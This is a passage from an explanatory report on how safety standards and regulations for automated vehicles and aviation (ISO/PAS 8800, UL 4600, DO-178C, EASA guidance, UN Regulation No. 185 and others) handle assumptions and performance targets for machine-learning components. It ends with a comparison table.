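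This chain is traceable because a reviewer could follow every step, but it ends with a requirement for labels. It does not determine how many half-hidden pedestrians the detector may miss or how far away it must find them. To set those limits, the team would need braking distances, a frame rate and an acceptable risk, as in the stopped-car derivation. The paper calls its example rough and recommends more research on deriving measures for AI components from system-level safety measures.

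ISO/PAS 8800 also contains processes for monitoring the AI component's performance throughout its life. Monitoring performance can miss changes that invalidate a safety assumption. For example, a detector's recall can stay at 0.90 for years while the share of pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk doubles.

### The line between AI and everything else

*What's Really Different with AI?*, by authors from TU Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, also criticises the division of labour among these documents. It argues that research, standards and regulation separate AI-related safety problems from others "too stringently".

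The paper argues that any automated vehicle on the open road will meet situations its developers did not foresee, even if people wrote all of its software by hand. A hand-written detector would also need a careful description of the conditions it will face. Learned components differ in that they depend on data sets and labels, their inner workings are opaque, and a small change in their input can cause a large change in their output. The paper therefore recommends that engineers start with a single hazard analysis based on the vehicle's behaviour, and only afterwards split it into separate analyses of hardware faults, sensor limits and AI errors.

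Differing definitions of AI make the division harder to apply. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system so broadly that the term could include any sufficiently complex rule-based program. The definition in ISO/PAS 8800 excludes such programs. Rule-based braking software could therefore count as AI under the Act but not under ISO/PAS 8800.

The two accidents described earlier support the criticism. Uber's engineers assumed that pedestrians cross only near crosswalks, and Cruise's software moved the car without establishing that nobody was underneath. Both assumptions would have been just as dangerous in a vehicle without neural networks, and a team looking only for AI-related problems might well have overlooked them.

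The criticism is less convincing for testing. In the assessment of the Apollo driving system, the developers had met all the requirements for traditional software but few of those for machine learning. Such a team needs separate requirements for learned components, because good practice in traditional software does not include checking whether misses come in runs or whether annotators agree on what counts as a pedestrian. The paper accepts that AI-specific analyses are necessary, so the dispute is mainly about when they should begin.

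### Safety cases for whole vehicles

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers vehicles that drive themselves under certain conditions, with or without a person who must be ready to take over. It is mainly guidance and gives an overview of how to design, verify and validate the complete vehicle. A team can use it to organise the work that the narrower standards require, but it contains no formula for converting a crash rate into a miss rate.

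UL 4600 is an American standard first published in 2020, with a third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case for the whole product, with claims, arguments and evidence, which an independent assessor must review. It lists many topics that the safety case must address but sets few numerical limits. The manufacturer decides what level of risk is acceptable and must defend that decision. It can also choose the notation, so a formal model is optional.

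UL 4600 has the most specific rules for the period after deployment. Manufacturers must define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that each have a threshold and are tied to a claim in the safety case. If the fleet's data cross the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, a team might assume that cars ahead brake harder than 6 m/s² no more than once in 100,000 km. The indicator would be how often the cars that the fleet follows brake that hard. If that rate reached twice the assumed value, the team would have to revise the safety case.

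An indicator of this kind would have suited the assumption in Tempe that people cross only at crosswalks, because counting people who crossed elsewhere could have shown it was false. This only works for assumptions that somebody has written down. UL 4600's lists of topics help people write them down, though no list can be complete.

### Why aviation software has no failure rate

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to meet objectives such as reviewing requirements, tracing them to code and testing the code. The software's assurance level, from A to E, determines which objectives apply. Level A has 71 and level D has 26. The standard sets no limits on the probability of failure.

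By convention, aviation engineers do not calculate a reliability for software itself, partly because software does not wear out. A program with an error fails every time it receives the input that exposes the error. Engineers therefore treat software failures as development mistakes and try to prevent them by working carefully. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes this convention in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The usual view is that recognised development methods adequately reduce the risk of a dangerous error.

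There is also a practical reason. The committee behind DO-178 considered the available ways of estimating failure rates in software and found none that it could trust to the required level. Simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a limit, testers need about three divided by that limit in failure-free hours:

| Effect of a failure | Software level | Usual limit per flight hour, large aeroplanes | Failure-free hours needed |
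|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 3,000 |
| Major | C | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 10<sup>-7</sup> | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | A | 10<sup>-9</sup> | 3 billion |

Three billion hours is more than 300,000 years. For a minor failure, on the other hand, a test of 3,000 hours is quite feasible.

Standards for the whole aircraft are stricter about assumptions. ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, requires engineers to state their assumptions explicitly, justify them with data and pass them on to those who need them. A formal model is optional here too. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to use mathematical proof in place of some reviews and tests, but they can meet every objective without such proof.

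### EASA's departure for machine learning

A neural network complicates this arrangement because its developers know that it will sometimes be wrong and cannot remove all of its errors by working more carefully. EASA's concept paper therefore drops the convention for learned components. When a safety assessment must be quantitative, the performance scores should give a conservative estimate of how likely each kind of failure is. The scores must also reflect the component's reliability, so a team can't choose whichever score makes its network look best.

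The concept paper sketches a sequence of steps that fits the earlier runway-sign example. Engineers describe the network's inputs and outputs and list its failure modes, such as missing a sign. They choose a score, for instance the miss rate per image, and convert it into a probability of failure. They add a margin because the network may do worse on new images than on the test images. Then they analyse how later processing, in this example the rule of 6 detections in 12 images, changes that probability. They also look for regions of the operating conditions with unusually high error rates, and finally write the safety requirements.

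These steps determine what engineers must produce, but they leave open the hardest calculation, which is how much later processing helps. EASA notes that such processing usually improves performance or reduces the impact of the network's failures. The size of the benefit depends heavily on whether errors in successive images are independent, as in the runway-sign example. EASA warns engineers to check that duplicated items have uncorrelated errors, but that warning covers two components side by side, not one network processing twelve images of the same sign.

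Pai wrote the derivation for runway signs partly because of this gap. He thinks the guidance does not make clear how to derive valid performance requirements from a safety objective, or which scores and values would be acceptable. EASA acknowledges some of the difficulty, saying in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. It also warns in the main text that the estimated errors are averages. Averages can be misleading, as with TaxiNet, where the pooled result was wrong for both bright and dark images.

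EASA treats assumptions more explicitly. Applicants must document how people will operate the system, including its operating conditions, limitations and assumptions, and the safety assessment includes a step to define and validate assumptions. After approval, applicants must continue the assessment using data and incident reports from operation. However, developers had received no further guidance on how to define the operating conditions of the system and of its learned part, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a procedure.

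EASA will initially accept learned components only if they contain no items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. It cites limited experience and a lack of methods. The table above suggests another reason, since statistical testing becomes infeasible at about the same point.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human supervision (EASA, 2026). The binding rules are also unfinished. EASA's first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had still not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

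### A joint standard that is still a draft

Aviation authorities normally rely on standards that industry committees write for both the United States and Europe. For machine learning, the American body SAE and the European body EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. Its standard will be numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee missed that target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee's next meeting is on 7 December. Two companion reports containing supporting information and examples of use are due in mid-2027.

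*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the draft as it stood in about 2025. The draft places a separate development cycle for machine learning between the existing system standards and the existing software and hardware standards. Engineers take the functional requirements that the system assigns to the learned component, check that they are correct and complete, then build and verify the model. They must then show that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did in training. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

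The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that the draft emphasises the development process and gives too little weight to the finished product. The FAA would rather have applicants set requirements for the trained model's precision, expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes, among other things, and then prove that the deployed system meets them.

The FAA's argument is reasonable, because a team could follow every step of a process and still install a detector that misses too many signs. But the FAA's list covers only properties of the model. An applicant who promises an expected error of 5% still has to explain why 5% is safe, which requires considering the rest of the aircraft.

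Until the standard is finished, both authorities decide case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose it as a low-risk trial at level D. From the beginning, the evidence it gave the FAA included a written description of the operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The company and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

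### Binding rules in December 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 (adopted version published by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A parallel global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

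UN Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December. The treaty behind it gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the regulation could not take effect before the last week of the month.

The co-chair of the group that drafted the proposed UN regulation said it relies more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft global regulation contains no single "bright-line performance metric". Manufacturers must also combine simulation, track tests and tests on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and equip vehicles to record data relevant to safety.

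The rules therefore let authorities examine a manufacturer's assumptions, but much depends on which arguments they accept as good. A detailed guide to interpreting the rules was still a draft in spring 2026, and a revised version was due that September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Without such a guide, one authority might reject a crash calculation that assumes misses are independent while another approves it.

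Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which the Commission amended in 2026, is already in force in the EU. It requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the risk, derive validation targets for the vehicle from them and report on the vehicle's safety in service. Unlike the UN rules, it also fixes some assumptions in law, such as that a pedestrian crosses at no more than 5 km/h and that a vehicle brakes at 6 m/s². This makes results comparable between manufacturers, but it could also lead a company to design for pedestrians within that limit and neglect those who run. The regulation sets no performance threshold for a detector. UN regulations can enter EU type approval either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025), so manufacturers may eventually be able to choose between the UN and EU rules.

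The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it requires the government to monitor how the vehicles perform. In 2025 the government announced that it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. The comparison with human drivers is a system safety requirement stated in words, which must be expressed in numbers before anyone can derive a miss rate from it.

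In the United States, federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and manufacturers certify that they comply. Federal regulators have traditionally not required a safety case before a company sells an automated vehicle, though since 2021 they have required companies to report certain crashes. At the UN meeting in January 2026, the American representative praised the draft global regulation and said her government planned to publish it for public comment. Adopting it would still require a domestic rulemaking. For now, an American manufacturer that writes down its assumptions does so mainly because of voluntary standards such as UL 4600, because a state demands evidence, or because it expects to defend itself in court.

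### The standards compared

None of these documents requires a formal model of the system. The table leaves out the joint aviation standard, which may still change, and includes the two IEEE standards on the behaviour of other road users.

| Standard or rule | Written assumptions | Formal model | Component targets derived from system requirements | Assumptions checked after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
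| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 | Required by definition | Not required | Not covered | Not specified |
| ISO 26262 | Required for parts developed out of context | Formal notation recommended | Required for safety requirements; failure rates only for hardware | Field monitoring for safety problems |
| ISO 21448 | ODD, driving policy and triggering conditions | Not required | Risk must meet acceptance criteria; no method for the component | Required (Clause 13) |
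| ISO/PAS 8800 | Required in the safety argument | Not required | Required, without a method | Monitoring of AI performance |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Guidance | Not required | Guidance, without a formula | Guidance |
| UL 4600 | Required in the safety case | Not required | Manufacturer must justify its own targets | Required, through safety performance indicators |
| IEEE 2846 and 3321 | Required for other road users' behaviour | Bounds in mathematical form | Not covered | Guidance on updating values |
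| DO-178C with ARP4754 | Required at system level | Optional | Assurance level, no failure rate | Through reports of problems in service |
| EASA concept paper | Expected, including validation | Not required | Expected where the assessment is quantitative; outline of steps only | Expected, with operational data |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Through the safety case | Not required | No targets for components | Monitoring and reporting in service |
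| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Some fixed in the regulation | Not required | Targets for the vehicle only | Reporting in service |
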